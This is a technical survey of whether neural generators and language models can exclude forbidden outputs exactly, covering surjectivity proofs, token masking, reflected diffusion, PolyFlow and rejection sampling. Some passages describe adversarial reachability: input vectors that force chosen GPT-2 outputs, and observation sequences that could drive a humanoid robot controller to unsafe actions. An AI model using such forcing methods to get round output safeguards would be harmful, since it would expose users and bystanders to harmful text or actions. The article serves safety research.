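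Cooper and colleagues measured how often models reproduce passages from their training data. When they gave Meta's Llama 1 13B the beginning of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, it produced the exact continuation with probability 0.143. Including two near-copies raised the total to 0.358, and one of them was more likely than the exact text. For some other passages, the exact text had no measurable probability, while its near-copies had a total probability of more than 0.85. In those cases, excluding only the exact text would have done almost nothing to prevent the model from reproducing the passage nearly word for word.

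Small probabilities can also add up over the length of a text. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) study outputs that never occur in the training data, however large it is. The tokenizer that prepares the data always splits a given text into tokens in the same way. For GPT-2, it encodes "the" as a single token, never as "t" followed by "he". The trained model can still produce the word as two tokens, though each such non-standard split usually has a tiny probability.

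Vieira and colleagues estimated the effect of removing all nonstandard encodings and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of every standard encoding would grow by a factor of about 2.6 (1.4 bits). The standard encodings therefore have a total probability of only about 38 percent, so about 60 percent of the texts that the model generates without a prompt contain at least one nonstandard encoding. These errors are harmless because a reader sees the same letters either way, but they show that a tiny leakage per token can add up to a large one over a whole text.

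Generating many texts has the same effect as running the fleet of robots. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may behave safely in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. They measure the probability that a request produces a behavior rather than the probability of one particular answer.

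### Tokens that can never rank first

Some tokens can never be the most likely choice, whatever the prompt. If a token's vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

For example, suppose that three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a fourth has (0, 0), which lies inside the triangle they form. The fourth token's logit is always 0, and at least one of the others is always 0 or higher, so greedy decoding would never produce the fourth token, except perhaps in a tie. But if the hidden vector is (1, 0), the four logits are 1, −1, −1 and 0, and ordinary sampling would produce the fourth token with a probability of 22 percent.

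Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched published models for tokens that can never be the most probable. They needed an exact method because many models also add a fixed number to each token's logit, which complicates the geometry. They found no such tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2, but found some in 13 of 143 translation models, all 13 from the same family. Most of these tokens were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were recognizable word stems. When the vectors have many coordinates, a token's vector rarely lies inside the shape formed by the others. With 10,000 random token vectors, they expect no such tokens once the vectors have more than about 30 coordinates.

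Later work suggests that a small hidden vector restricts a model less than researchers once thought. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two coordinates are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision, whatever the vocabulary size. For example, a model can have all its token vectors on a circle, where none lies inside the shape formed by the others. Basri and Jacobs (2026) show in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even random token vectors allow accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens.

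Godey and Artzi proved that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They trained models with 576 coordinates on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single token. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the models failed to learn the language properly at any learning rate tested. A developer still has to check a trained model's weights to know whether it has tokens that can never rank first.

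### Masked-diffusion text models

Masked-diffusion models start with a text made entirely of blanks and fill these in over several steps, in varying order rather than left to right, usually by drawing tokens from a softmax. At every step, the drawn tokens have a positive chance of all matching a given target string of the right length, so the string has positive probability whichever blanks the model fills first. If the model also normalizes its final hidden vectors, the floor of exp(−2B)/V applies to each draw. As with ordinary language models, a sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens can give some strings zero probability.

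## Whether every output has an input that produces it

An output can be likely under random sampling even though no prompt makes it the model's top choice. Suppose a language model gives "no" a probability of 51 percent and "yes" 49 percent after every prompt. Ordinary sampling returns "yes" about half the time, but greedy decoding never does, because it always picks the most likely option.

Whether some input yields an output is a different question from how probable the output is. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) uses vocabulary from control theory, calling an output reachable from a given starting text if some added prompt makes the model produce it. Jiang and Haghtalab also ask whether some input yields a given output, but for neural networks in general, and they treat each trained network as a fixed function from input vectors to output vectors.

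A function is surjective if every point of the output space comes from at least one input. Jiang and Haghtalab call a function almost surjective if the outputs it misses have zero total volume. They call an architecture almost always surjective if its function is almost surjective for all parameter settings outside a set of zero volume.

### The theorem and its proof

Modern networks consist largely of blocks of the form

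g(x) = x + f(N(x)).

N is a normalization, which rescales a vector to a roughly fixed length, and f is the block's main computation. Adding x back at the end is called a residual connection.

Theorem. If f and N are continuous and the outputs of N are bounded, then g is surjective.

A one-dimensional example shows this. Let N(x) = x/√(x² + 1), which always lies between −1 and 1, and let f multiply by −5. The block then changes its input by at most 5, so g(100) is at least 95 and g(−100) is at most −95. Since g is continuous, it takes every value between −95 and 95, and the same argument with larger inputs covers the rest of the line. Some outputs have several inputs. For example, the inputs 0 and about ±4.9 all produce the output 0.

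In more dimensions, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a solid ball to itself leaves at least one point where it is. Because N has bounded outputs and f is continuous, the length of f(N(x)) never exceeds some number M. For a target output y, define

F(x) = y − f(N(x)).

The length of F(x) is at most ‖y‖ + M, so F maps the ball of that radius into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, some x* in the ball satisfies x* = y − f(N(x*)). Rearranging gives g(x*) = y.

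The proof uses nothing else about f, which can be a network of any depth and steepness. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) gives a general form of the fixed-point step, in which any continuous computation that passes through a normalization layer has a fixed point, whatever its Lipschitz constant. The result also holds for all weights. Even if all the weights in f are zero, g returns its input unchanged, so it is still surjective.

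Continuity matters, and it depends on a small constant, ε, that Jiang and Haghtalab leave out of their formula for N. In practice, programs divide by √(x² + ε) instead of |x|. Without ε, a one-dimensional N gives 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, so the block x + N(x) never produces a number between −1 and 1. With ε = 0.00001, the value in a small language model that Finlayson and colleagues tested, the block is continuous and can produce any real number. If x is a standard Gaussian latent, the probability of an output between −1 and 1 is then 1.4 percent.

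Normalized blocks with residual connections are continuous and reach every output, though they aren't invertible. By the full-support theorem, they therefore give every open region positive probability when the latent is Gaussian. A continuous generator only needs to be almost surjective for this to hold, because an open region has volume and can't consist entirely of missed outputs.

### Results by architecture

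Jiang and Haghtalab also examine the parts of such blocks, some of which are not surjective by themselves. Attention, for example, replaces the vector at each position of a sequence with a weighted average of transformed vectors from that position and earlier ones. The weights come from a softmax. Linear attention, of which retention is the simplest version, omits the softmax.

| Network | Does it reach every output? |
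|---|---|
| Continuous block with a normalized input and a residual connection | Yes, for all weights |
| Retention and several other linear attention layers | Almost always |
| Two-layer leaky ReLU network, all layers equally wide | Almost always |
| GeLU network with a residual connection, then normalization (equal widths, no bias terms) | Almost always reaches every point on the surface that normalization allows, and nothing else |
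| Two-layer ReLU or GeLU network with a wider hidden layer | No, for a set of weights with positive volume |
| Softmax attention alone | No, for a set of weights with positive volume |
| Transformer that takes its own output vector as its next input | No pair of successive outputs can be chosen freely, for any weights |

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. Jiang and Haghtalab state their surjectivity result for leaky ReLU too broadly, since they apply it to any hidden layer at least as wide as the input. For example, with a single input x and a factor of 0.1, two hidden units can compute the leaky ReLU of x and of −x. Their sum is 0.9|x|, which is never negative, and the output still has a lower limit if the weights change slightly. An appendix to the same paper proves surjectivity for wider layers under an extra condition on the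 weights, which this example violates.

The negative result for ordinary ReLU networks is similar. If every hidden unit feeds into the first output coordinate with a positive weight, that coordinate can't fall below a fixed limit. The same holds for GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU whose output never goes below about −0.17. The set of such weight settings has positive volume but may be tiny. With 100 hidden units and random signs, all the weights would be positive in about one setting out of 10³⁰. The result rules out a general theorem, but it doesn't show that typical trained networks miss any outputs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that checking whether a particular network can produce every output is NP-hard, even with two layers and a single output number.

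Softmax attention can fail because it may ignore large inputs. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, the first input is 0, and at the second position the softmax weighs the second input a by exp(−a²) against 1 for the first. The second output is then

a · exp(−a²)/(1 + exp(−a²)),

which never exceeds 0.28 in size. A larger a contributes less, so no input gives a first output of 0 and a second output of 1. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes a related limit for a user who controls only some of the tokens. Certain outputs of an attention layer stay out of reach whatever the user writes, though a longer controlled text leaves fewer of them.

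### Transformers, diffusion samplers and robots

A Transformer is surjective even though its attention layers and GeLU networks may not be. Each layer applies attention to a normalized input and adds the result to the unnormalized vectors. It then does the same with a small GeLU network. The theorem covers both steps, and a composition of surjective functions is surjective. Training changes only the weights, so safety training cannot make any output vector unreachable.

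Deterministic diffusion and flow-matching samplers repeatedly replace x with x + h · v(x, t). If the network that computes v begins by normalizing x, as Jiang and Haghtalab say is typical, every step is surjective for any step length h. Such a network can't compute the velocity tanh(x) − x, whose long steps miss part of the real line, because the −x term grows without limit.

The same reasoning covers many samplers that add noise at every step except the last. In the last step, they subtract a multiple of the predicted noise from the final noisy point and rescale the result. If the predicted noise is bounded, any output is possible, so every open region has positive probability.

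Jiang and Haghtalab consider a published humanoid robot controller, a Transformer that reads its past observations and actions and outputs the next action. With the past fixed, the latest observation passes through normalized blocks with residual connections, so for any next action, some value of that observation produces it. Repeating this argument for each step shows that some sequence of observations leads to almost any sequence of actions, including unsafe ones. Their example of such an input is a video clip played to the robot. In the proof, an attacker can choose each observation vector freely, but a real camera or joint sensor may be unable to produce the required vector.

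The fresh observation at each step is essential. Each Transformer layer can move the vector at a given position by only a limited distance, so the whole network moves it by at most some constant C. If the network's first output vector becomes its next input in place of a fresh observation, no starting sequence can produce a second output more than C away from the first.

### Free vectors and real prompts

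The theorem assumes that the network can take any vector as input. A user of a language model chooses tokens, and each token has one fixed input vector, so prompts of limited length give only a finite set of points in a continuous space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) calls everything between these points "holes" because no prompt leads there.

Unlike the map from free vectors, the map from prompts to hidden vectors is almost always one-to-one but misses nearly all of the space. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) prove that different prompts lead to different hidden vectors, except for weights that training would almost never produce. The hidden vectors that prompts produce can't even come close to every point, because token vectors have limited length and Transformer layers keep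 bounded vectors bounded, as *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) notes.

Harmful text may still be reachable despite these holes. A language model outputs tokens, and a whole region of hidden vectors leads to the same token, so a prompt only has to produce one vector in the right region. Jiang and Haghtalab accept that their theorems don't directly cover prompt attacks, so the question remains open for ordinary users. Earlier theoretical work argued that suitable prompts can raise the probability of any behavior that a model exhibits with positive probability.

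Even when input vectors can be chosen freely and can produce every possible last hidden vector, they may not be able to force every token. In nearly all current models, the final normalization fixes the length of the last hidden vector, so an input can give it any direction, but the other tokens keep their minimum probability. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that some input makes a chosen token practically certain, but their argument requires a very long hidden vector parallel to that token's vector. Finlayson and colleagues show that the possible logits in models with this normalization lie on a high-dimensional ellipse.

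Some tokens can't rank first for any hidden vector, so surjectivity can't make them rank first. Grivas and colleagues add that in models with a fixed bias on each logit, whether a token can rank first may also depend on how long the hidden vector can be. Even with free inputs, greedy decoding can choose a token only if it ranks first for some hidden vector that normalization allows.

Experiments suggest that models can still produce a wide range of outputs. Jiang and Haghtalab took 20 sentences of 7 to 37 words from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2, a model from 2019, can't have seen in training. They also made 25 sequences of up to 50 random words. They found input vectors that made GPT-2 output each of the 45 texts. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that a single vector can make Llama 3.1 8B reproduce a text of up to 1,568 tokens, or nearly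 800 tokens of random words.

A model that reproduces a copyrighted article from such an input need not have memorized the article, since the input may have supplied it. A function that returns its input unchanged is also surjective, yet it reveals nothing its user didn't already have. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore consider the risk moderate for text, where an attacker usually wants information they don't have, and greater for robotics, where an attacker may know exactly which movement would cause harm. With text, an attacker may also benefit from forcing only the opening of an answer, if that makes a harmful continuation more likely.

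### Existence and difficulty

Brouwer's theorem proves that a suitable input exists but doesn't show how to find it. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives an example in a network that applies the same block repeatedly. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the block has a fixed point, but from some starting points the repeated computation never settles there and keeps moving within a bounded region.

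Such difficulty is weak protection. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that a problem can be intractable in the worst case but easy in many of the cases that matter, and an attacker needs only some of them. Successful attacks on deployed models are common, which supports this view.

Researchers can also use sampling to estimate which outputs a realistic user can obtain. *GenCtrl* (2026) develops such estimates, with probabilistic guarantees, for text and image models. *Controllable AI* (2026) reports a test of Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, on a task where the user tries to set how formal a text is. After five turns of feedback, the formality levels that the user could obtain from at least 90 percent of starting contexts covered barely half the range. Such estimates help judge how well people can steer a model, but they can't establish that no input produces a given output. They would count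 an output as out of reach if only one context in a hundred allowed it, or if it required a kind of prompt the test didn't include.

A proof that a model isn't surjective wouldn't show that it's safe either, because the outputs it can't produce may all be harmless. The squaring generator never produces a negative number, but it can produce every number in a forbidden region from 9 to 16.

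## Designs that exclude a region exactly

A model can give a forbidden region exactly zero probability if its design violates a premise of the impossibility results. For continuous outputs, the premises are that the latent can take any value, that the generator is continuous, and that its outputs reach either the region itself or both sides of it. For text, the main premise is that the program samples from a softmax over the whole vocabulary.

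Changing the training objective does not break any of these premises. In *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching via Randomized Exploration*, Huan, Liu and Aeron (2025) add a penalty to the flow-matching loss for the average distance between generated outputs and the allowed set. When they have only a yes-or-no test for allowed outputs, they add random noise to the velocity during training and reward paths that end at an allowed output. Both methods make forbidden outputs rarer in their tests. But the model still starts from a Gaussian latent and follows a learned velocity, and the mathematical result behind the second method assumes that the model's outputs have positive density everywhere.

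### Output layers that never leave the allowed set

The tanh and ReLU layers in earlier sections limit one coordinate at a time. *PolyFlow* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to any convex polytope. A convex polytope is a flat-sided region, such as a box, that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

Their model draws its starting point from a ball that fits inside the polytope. At each step, the network outputs a direction d and a number γ between 0 and 1. The program follows the direction d from the current point x until it hits a wall at some point r, and then moves a share γ of the way there:

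x → x + γ(r − x).

If the polytope is defined by aᵢ · x ≤ bᵢ for each wall i, the ray x + s·d reaches wall i at s = (bᵢ − aᵢ · x)/(aᵢ · d), and the smallest positive s gives r. In the unit square, a ray from (0.5, 0.5) in the direction (3, 1) hits the right wall at (1, 0.67). With γ = 0.4, the point moves to (0.7, 0.57).

Since x and r both belong to the polytope, so does every point between them. In exact arithmetic, the leakage is therefore zero for any network weights and any number of steps. Ma and colleagues note that ordinary flow matching, by contrast, can leave the allowed set even if the starting points and the data all lie inside it, because the learned velocity is slightly wrong or the steps are too long.

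PolyFlow was tested on planning paths through a maze. A maze isn't convex, so its free space was divided into a sequence of convex corridors. The comparison included methods that push paths away from walls (SafeFlow, RoSD, ReSD and TVSD) and one that truncates violations during sampling (FlowTrunc). The table shows the share of paths that met every constraint. PolyFlow used 10 steps in both columns, while the other methods used 200 or 256 in the first.

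| Method | Default number of steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PolyFlow | 100% | 100% |
| RoSD | 98% | 99% |
| SafeFlow | 96.5% | 53% |
| TVSD | 94.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary flow matching | 76.5% | 84.5% |
| ReSD | 34% | 14.5% |
| FlowTrunc | 0% | 0% |

With 10 steps, the faster version of PolyFlow took 0.58 seconds, compared with 0.32 for ordinary flow matching and 7.6 for SafeFlow.

On five tasks with simulated walking robots, three competing methods also met every constraint, so PolyFlow's advantage there was mostly speed. It took less than a tenth of a second per trajectory, while the others took between 0.4 and 15 seconds. On one task, all three competitors matched the data better than PolyFlow did. In four of the tasks, the constraints applied to the model's predicted states, not to the robot's commands, so the robot could still violate them when it carried out the plan.

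To use PolyFlow, a developer has to write the allowed set as inequalities in the model's output coordinates. This is easy for joint limits but much harder for a rule like "the arm doesn't touch the table", which is a curved and usually non-convex condition on the joint angles.

### Reflecting walls

Reflected diffusion models keep every sample inside a chosen domain by reflecting the noise at the boundary. In *Reflected Diffusion Models* (Lou and Ermon, 2023), this applies to the noise that corrupts the training data, so with enough noise the data spread evenly over the domain. To generate an output, the program starts from a uniform random point in the domain, takes denoising steps, and reflects any point that crosses the boundary back inside. On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, a step from 0.9 to 1.2 ends at 0.8. This keeps the output inside the domain regardless of the score the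 network has learned.

The theory requires the domain to be bounded and connected, with a boundary regular enough that a ball of some fixed size can touch each boundary point from outside. These conditions allow nonconvex domains, such as a square room with a round pillar in the middle, so reflection can exclude an obstacle that a path can go around. If the allowed set is two separate rooms, a continuous path that bounces off the walls can't get from one to the other.

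The main computational burden is in training, which requires the score of noise reflected at the boundary. This score has no simple formula for a general domain, so Lou and Ermon approximate it with about five terms of a series. In the worst case, the computation grows like dᵏ for d coordinates and k terms, which is about 3 × 10¹⁷ for a small color image with 3,072 values and k = 5. In a box, the coordinates don't interact, and the computation falls to kd, or about 15,000. On CIFAR-10, their model reached an FID of 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.20 of a similar standard diffusion model.

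*Reflected Flow Matching* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the series by adding reflection to flow matching. The training paths between noise and data must stay inside the domain. Straight lines work for a convex domain, but a half ring and a cup-shaped region needed specially designed curved paths. *Diffusion Models for Constrained Domains* (Fishman, Klarner and colleagues, 2023) applies reflection to polytopes and to certain sets of matrices, with examples from robotics and protein design. It also studies an alternative that changes how the model measures distance, so that the walls are infinitely far away and the noise shrinks near them. In continuous time the path never reaches a wall, but a computer takes finite steps, so the sampler still projects points back into the domain.

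Many ordinary image models do something similar when they clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 255 at each step. Lou and Ermon prove that clipping and reflection agree in the limit of very small steps. With finite steps, a sampler that clips a point and then adds Gaussian noise must leave out the noise at the last step, or the output can fall outside the range.

Cont (2026) explains in *Probability flow ODEs in score-based and reflected diffusion models* that the deterministic version of reflected diffusion has no reflection. Its paths stay inside the allowed region because the exact velocity at the boundary runs along the boundary. A learned velocity may point slightly outward, and a long step can cross the boundary even if the velocity is right. In either case, the leakage is zero only if the program adds its own correction.

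Reflection can also hide the fact that a model is badly trained. *Should the Boundary Term Be Learned in Reflected Diffusion?* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) calls this "reflection masking" and compares a model whose score behaved correctly at the walls with several models whose score didn't. With reflection after every step, all samples stayed inside the domain, and the correct model didn't consistently place them better. Without reflection, in one two-dimensional test, samples from the incorrect models ended up on average at least 4.3 units farther outside the domain than those from the correct one. A developer who uses reflection should therefore measure how much it has to correct, since all outputs will be allowed whether or not the model is well trained.

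### Projection and barrier functions

Projection replaces a forbidden point with the nearest allowed one. When applied after the last sampling step, it reduces leakage to zero, even if the allowed set has several separate pieces. It also adds the jump between pieces that a continuous generator can't make. Points just left of a gap's midpoint go to the gap's left edge, and points just right of the midpoint go to its right edge.

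Projection moves forbidden outputs onto the boundary of the allowed region. If numbers between −1 and 1 are forbidden, the linear generator g(z) = 10z produces a forbidden number 8 percent of the time. After projection, 4 percent of the outputs are exactly −1 and another 4 percent are exactly 1. Finding the nearest allowed point also requires solving an optimization problem, which is routine for a convex polytope but can be slow or unreliable for complicated shapes.

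Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, correct the path gradually instead. The developer supplies a barrier function h that is zero or positive on allowed outputs and negative on forbidden ones. A sample that starts as pure noise usually violates the constraint, so the sampler begins with a tolerance ε at least as large as the violation and shrinks it to zero by the last step. Let H = h(x) + ε. At each step, the program looks at the noise it has just drawn and adds the smallest push that achieves

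H(next) ≥ (1 − c) · H(now),

where c is a number between 0 and 1. Since H starts at zero or above, this condition keeps it from ever becoming negative. At the end ε is zero, so h(x) ≥ 0 and the output is allowed. The proof works for an allowed set of any shape.

This condition is hard to solve for the push, so the program enforces an approximate version that replaces h with a straight-line approximation at the current point. Suppose the allowed numbers are those from −1 to 1 and h(x) = 1 − x². At x = 0.9, h is 0.19 and its slope is −1.8. With c = 1, the largest value the theorem permits, the approximate condition allows a last step of up to 0.19/1.8 = 0.106, so the output could be 1.006, which is forbidden. With c = 0.005, a value that matches some of the experiments, a last step from the same point could reach at most 0.9005.

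Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on the total violation from this approximation, though they observed no violations in any experiment. The direction of the error depends on the curvature of h. If h is convex, as with h(x) = ‖x‖² − 1 for a robot that must stay outside a disc, a straight-line approximation never exceeds h, so the approximate condition implies the exact one under any of the three tolerance schedules they propose. The guarantee then holds as long as the program can find a push, which it can except where the slope of h is zero, as at the center of the disc.

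The method works with existing models without retraining. In tests on a diffusion model that generates bedroom pictures, it added about 13 percent to the sampling time, and the unconstrained part of the picture was about 10 percent less varied than usual. When the bottom third of the picture had to be dark, projecting at every step produced what looked like a strip of black tape, while the barrier method produced a coherent room.

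Gadginmath and colleagues also warn that, for latent diffusion models, the guarantee holds for the decoded image only up to the decoder's reconstruction error. This seems too pessimistic if the program evaluates h on the decoded image, because h ≥ 0 then means the image is allowed. The larger difficulty is that a neural decoder can make the boundary in latent space highly curved, which makes the straight-line approximation less reliable. Ma and colleagues report that with many constraints at once, as in their maze, earlier barrier methods often had no valid push, so they had to relax the constraints and lost their guarantee.

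### Choosing a piece first

A discrete random choice removes the continuous path between groups of outputs, but forbidden outputs get zero probability only if each choice leads to a generator that stays within one allowed group.

PolyFlow can serve as that generator. The floor around a square pillar in a square room isn't convex, but it can be cut into four rectangles. If the program picks a rectangle at random and runs PolyFlow inside it, no output lands in the pillar. In d dimensions, cutting one box out of a larger box leaves up to 2d convex pieces, which is up to 14 for an arm with seven joints, and several obstacles can require many more. The developer must know all the pieces, and the model has to learn how often to use each.

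Luzi and colleagues divide the training data by class label and train one GAN per class, so ten for CIFAR-10. The networks can share parameters, and the ensembles performed better than a single GAN even with fewer parameters in total. But this design doesn't exclude a region exactly, because nothing in an ordinary GAN prevents a generator trained on one class from producing an image outside that class.

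Discrete choices also make the density of a normalizing flow slow to compute. Cornish and colleagues point out that with L layers and a choice among I maps in each, the density is a sum over Iᴸ combinations. Ten maps in each of ten layers give ten billion combinations. An earlier design assigned each map its own part of the output space, which leaves only one term in the sum. However, the density then jumps at the borders between parts, which makes training difficult. The design's developers reported results only for simple two-dimensional data.

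Continuously indexed flows use a continuous index instead of a discrete one. The model draws a latent z, then a second random variable u whose distribution may depend on z, and outputs F(z; u), where F is invertible in z for each fixed u. The variable u can redirect a latent that would otherwise produce a forbidden output.

Letting the distribution of u depend on z can bring the leakage to zero without any steep map. Let the forbidden region be the interval from −1 to 1, and let F(z; u) = z + u. If z is zero or positive, the model draws u uniformly between 1 and 2; otherwise, it draws u uniformly between −2 and −1. Every output is then at least 1 or at most −1. For each fixed u, the map only shifts the line, so its bi-Lipschitz constant is 1. The distribution of u, rather than the map, changes abruptly at z = 0.

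Proposition 4.2 in their paper gives a general condition. Suppose that F is continuous in z and u together, that its outputs can come arbitrarily close to every point in the target's support, and that the boundary of this support has probability zero under the target. Then some distribution of u gives the model exactly the target's support if and only if, for every latent z, some u makes F(z; u) lie in that support. Proposition 4.3 adds that the model can match the whole target distribution if, for each z, varying u can produce every output. However, one could do this by drawing an output from the target and then picking a u that produces it, which moves the entire problem into the distribution of u.

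Both results describe what some distribution of u could achieve, and Cornish and colleagues caution that their practical version may not be flexible enough to achieve it. That version can't exclude any open region. It draws u from a Gaussian whose mean and spread depend on z, so the pair (z, u) can take any value. Since F is continuous and reaches every output, the full-support theorem applies to the pair. The better test scores of these flows show that they place probability more accurately, but don't show that they give the forbidden region zero probability.

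### Removing tokens from the choice

Masking a token means setting its logit to minus infinity before the softmax. The token's probability becomes exactly zero, and the softmax rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to sum to one. This works for any weights and any prompt, because the program samples only from the unmasked tokens.

To exclude a word such as "the", the program has to track the letters written so far and mask every token that would complete the word. Masking only the token "the" would still let the model spell the word as "t" and "he". A simple state machine can do the tracking and masking for any finite list of forbidden strings. The rule must be precise, because banning the letters "the" also blocks "other" and "weather".

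Grammar-constrained decoding uses a formal description of all allowed texts, such as valid JSON, a common format for structured data. At each position, the program masks every token that would make a valid text impossible, so every finished text is valid. If the program stops at a length limit, it can cut off a text before the last bracket, so it must also mask tokens that leave too little room to finish. These checks take extra computation at every token, though the program can do much of it in advance. A grammar restricts only the form of a text, so a valid JSON file can still contain instructions for making a poison.

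Truncated sampling removes tokens to which the model gives low probability. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose total probability is at least p. If three tokens have probabilities of 88, 12 and 0.0005 percent, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps the first two and gives the third a probability of exactly zero. The developer doesn't need to know anything about the forbidden region, but also can't choose it. Truncation removes rare harmless words along with harmful ones, and it stops removing a harmful word when the prompt makes that word likely.

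Sparse replacements for the softmax have the same weakness. Sparsemax, for example, gives token v the probability

p(v) = max(z_v − τ, 0),

where z_v is its logit and τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For logits of 1, 0.6 and −1, τ is 0.3, and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Since no probability can exceed one, τ is never more than 1 below the largest logit. Any token whose logit is at least 1 below the largest therefore gets exactly zero. Which tokens these are depends on the trained weights and the prompt, so sparsemax makes zeros possible but doesn't put them where the developer wants them.

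### How masking distorts the allowed texts

Masking can exclude a string exactly and still greatly change the rest of the distribution. Suppose a model writes two-word drink orders, starting with "hot" or "iced" with equal probability. After "hot" it writes "coffee" 99 percent of the time and "milk" 1 percent of the time. After "iced" it writes "coffee" or "tea" with equal probability. The developer forbids only "hot coffee".

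The program can't mask "hot", because "hot milk" is allowed, so half of all orders still start with "hot". In those orders, the program then masks "coffee", which leaves only "milk".

| Order | Original model | With masking | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot coffee | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| hot milk | 0.5% | 50% | 1% |
| iced coffee | 25% | 25% | 49.5% |
| iced tea | 25% | 25% | 49.5% |

The ideal result removes "hot coffee" and scales up the probability of every other output by the same factor. Masking instead makes "iced tea" half as likely as "hot milk", although it is 50 times as likely in the original model.

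To get the ideal result one word at a time, the program would have to look ahead. Let A(s) be the probability that the original model, after writing the text s, finishes with an allowed text. The correct probability of writing the token v next is

P(v | s) · A(s followed by v)/A(s).

A is 0.505 at the start of the order and 0.01 after "hot", so the correct probability of "hot" is 0.5 × 0.01/0.505, or about 1 percent. But masking treats every continuation with a positive A as equally safe, however small A is.

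A is easy to calculate for two words, but a 50-token continuation from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10²⁵⁰ possibilities. Some rules allow shortcuts, but Kim and colleagues' theorem on logic puzzles implies that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient autoregressive model can match the ideal distribution for every rule.

### Checking finished outputs

Rejection sampling generates a complete output, checks it, and starts again if the output is forbidden, so it does not need to look ahead. Because allowed outputs keep their relative probabilities, the result is exactly the ideal distribution. The method works for images, movements and text. It requires only a program that can tell whether a finished output is allowed, and the leakage is zero if that program makes no mistakes.

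If a share α of the model's outputs is allowed, the expected number of tries is 1/α. The drink model needs about two tries (1/0.505), and the continuous generator that leaks 8 percent into a gap needs about 1.09. If only one output in a thousand is allowed, the program needs a thousand tries on average, and one request in twenty takes about 3,000 or more.

Practical systems therefore limit the number of tries. If all n tries fail, which happens with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, the program can return a fixed output known to be safe, such as a refusal. The leakage stays at zero, but the fixed output becomes more common than it should be. If the program returns the last failed output instead, the guarantee no longer holds. Rejection also delays the answer, because the user can't see any of the text until all of it has passed the check.

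For a continuous generator, rejecting outputs is the same as discarding the latents that produce them. The remaining latents form separate groups with no path between them. Luzi and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the right distribution if the generator already produced the allowed outputs in the right proportions. They still advise against it, arguing that it requires a formula for the generator's output distribution, that learning the allowed latents with a mixture of Gaussians restricts them to round or elliptical groups, and that nobody can confirm the original proportions were right.

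The first two objections don't apply if the developer has a checker, because the program can run the generator and test each output without any formula. The third is correct, but it concerns the accuracy of the distribution, not leakage. The real obstacle for photographs of badgers and zebras is that nobody has a perfect checker.

When allowed outputs are rare, a better proposal can reduce the number of tries. GUARD, by Kim and colleagues, trains a second language model to write texts that usually pass the check, then applies rejection sampling to that model. Every returned text is allowed, but the relative probabilities may differ from the ideal ones.

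A single equation describes this trade-off. Let g be the ideal distribution, a′ the second model, α′ the share of its texts that pass, and g′ the distribution of the accepted texts. Then

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) + ln(1/α′).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the second distribution differs from the first and is zero when they are equal. The equation holds because g′ equals a′ divided by α′ on every allowed text. The first term on the right measures the distortion, and the second depends only on the average number of tries. Neither term can be negative, so making the second model close to the ideal distribution limits both. For example, if KL(g‖a′) is 1, the distortion is at most 1 and the program needs at most about 2.7 tries on average.

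The drink example shows the two extremes. If the proposals come from the original model, the distortion is zero and the second term is ln(1/0.505) = 0.68. If they come from the masked model, every order passes on the first try, but the distortion is 0.64.

In one experiment, Kim and colleagues required each text to contain the word "amazing". The original model met this condition only about twice in a thousand texts, so plain rejection would take several hundred tries. Asking for the word in the prompt made it much more common but also changed the texts, such as by moving the word toward the beginning. Training the second model to approximate the ideal distribution also greatly reduced the number of tries, and it kept the accepted texts closer to that distribution.

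### The mechanisms side by side

| Mechanism | What it can exclude | Is the leakage exactly zero? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyFlow | Everything outside a known convex polytope | Yes | Other shapes must be cut into convex pieces |
| Reflected diffusion | Everything outside a known connected domain with a regular boundary | Yes, if the program corrects the final point | Harder training; can hide a poor model |
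| Projection after the last step | Any region for which the program can find the nearest allowed point | Yes | Outputs pile up on the boundary |
| Barrier function | A region described by a smooth function | Yes under the full condition; not proved in general for the approximate one | Extra computation; many constraints can conflict |
| Discrete choice of piece | Gaps between known pieces | Only if each piece has an exact generator | More generators to train |
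| Continuously indexed flow with Gaussian u | No open region | No | No exact density |
| Token masks and grammars | Texts that break a rule the program can check token by token | Yes | Distorts the probabilities of allowed texts |
| Truncated sampling and sparsemax | Tokens that the model finds unlikely after a given prompt | Yes for those tokens, but the developer can't choose them | Loses rare harmless tokens |
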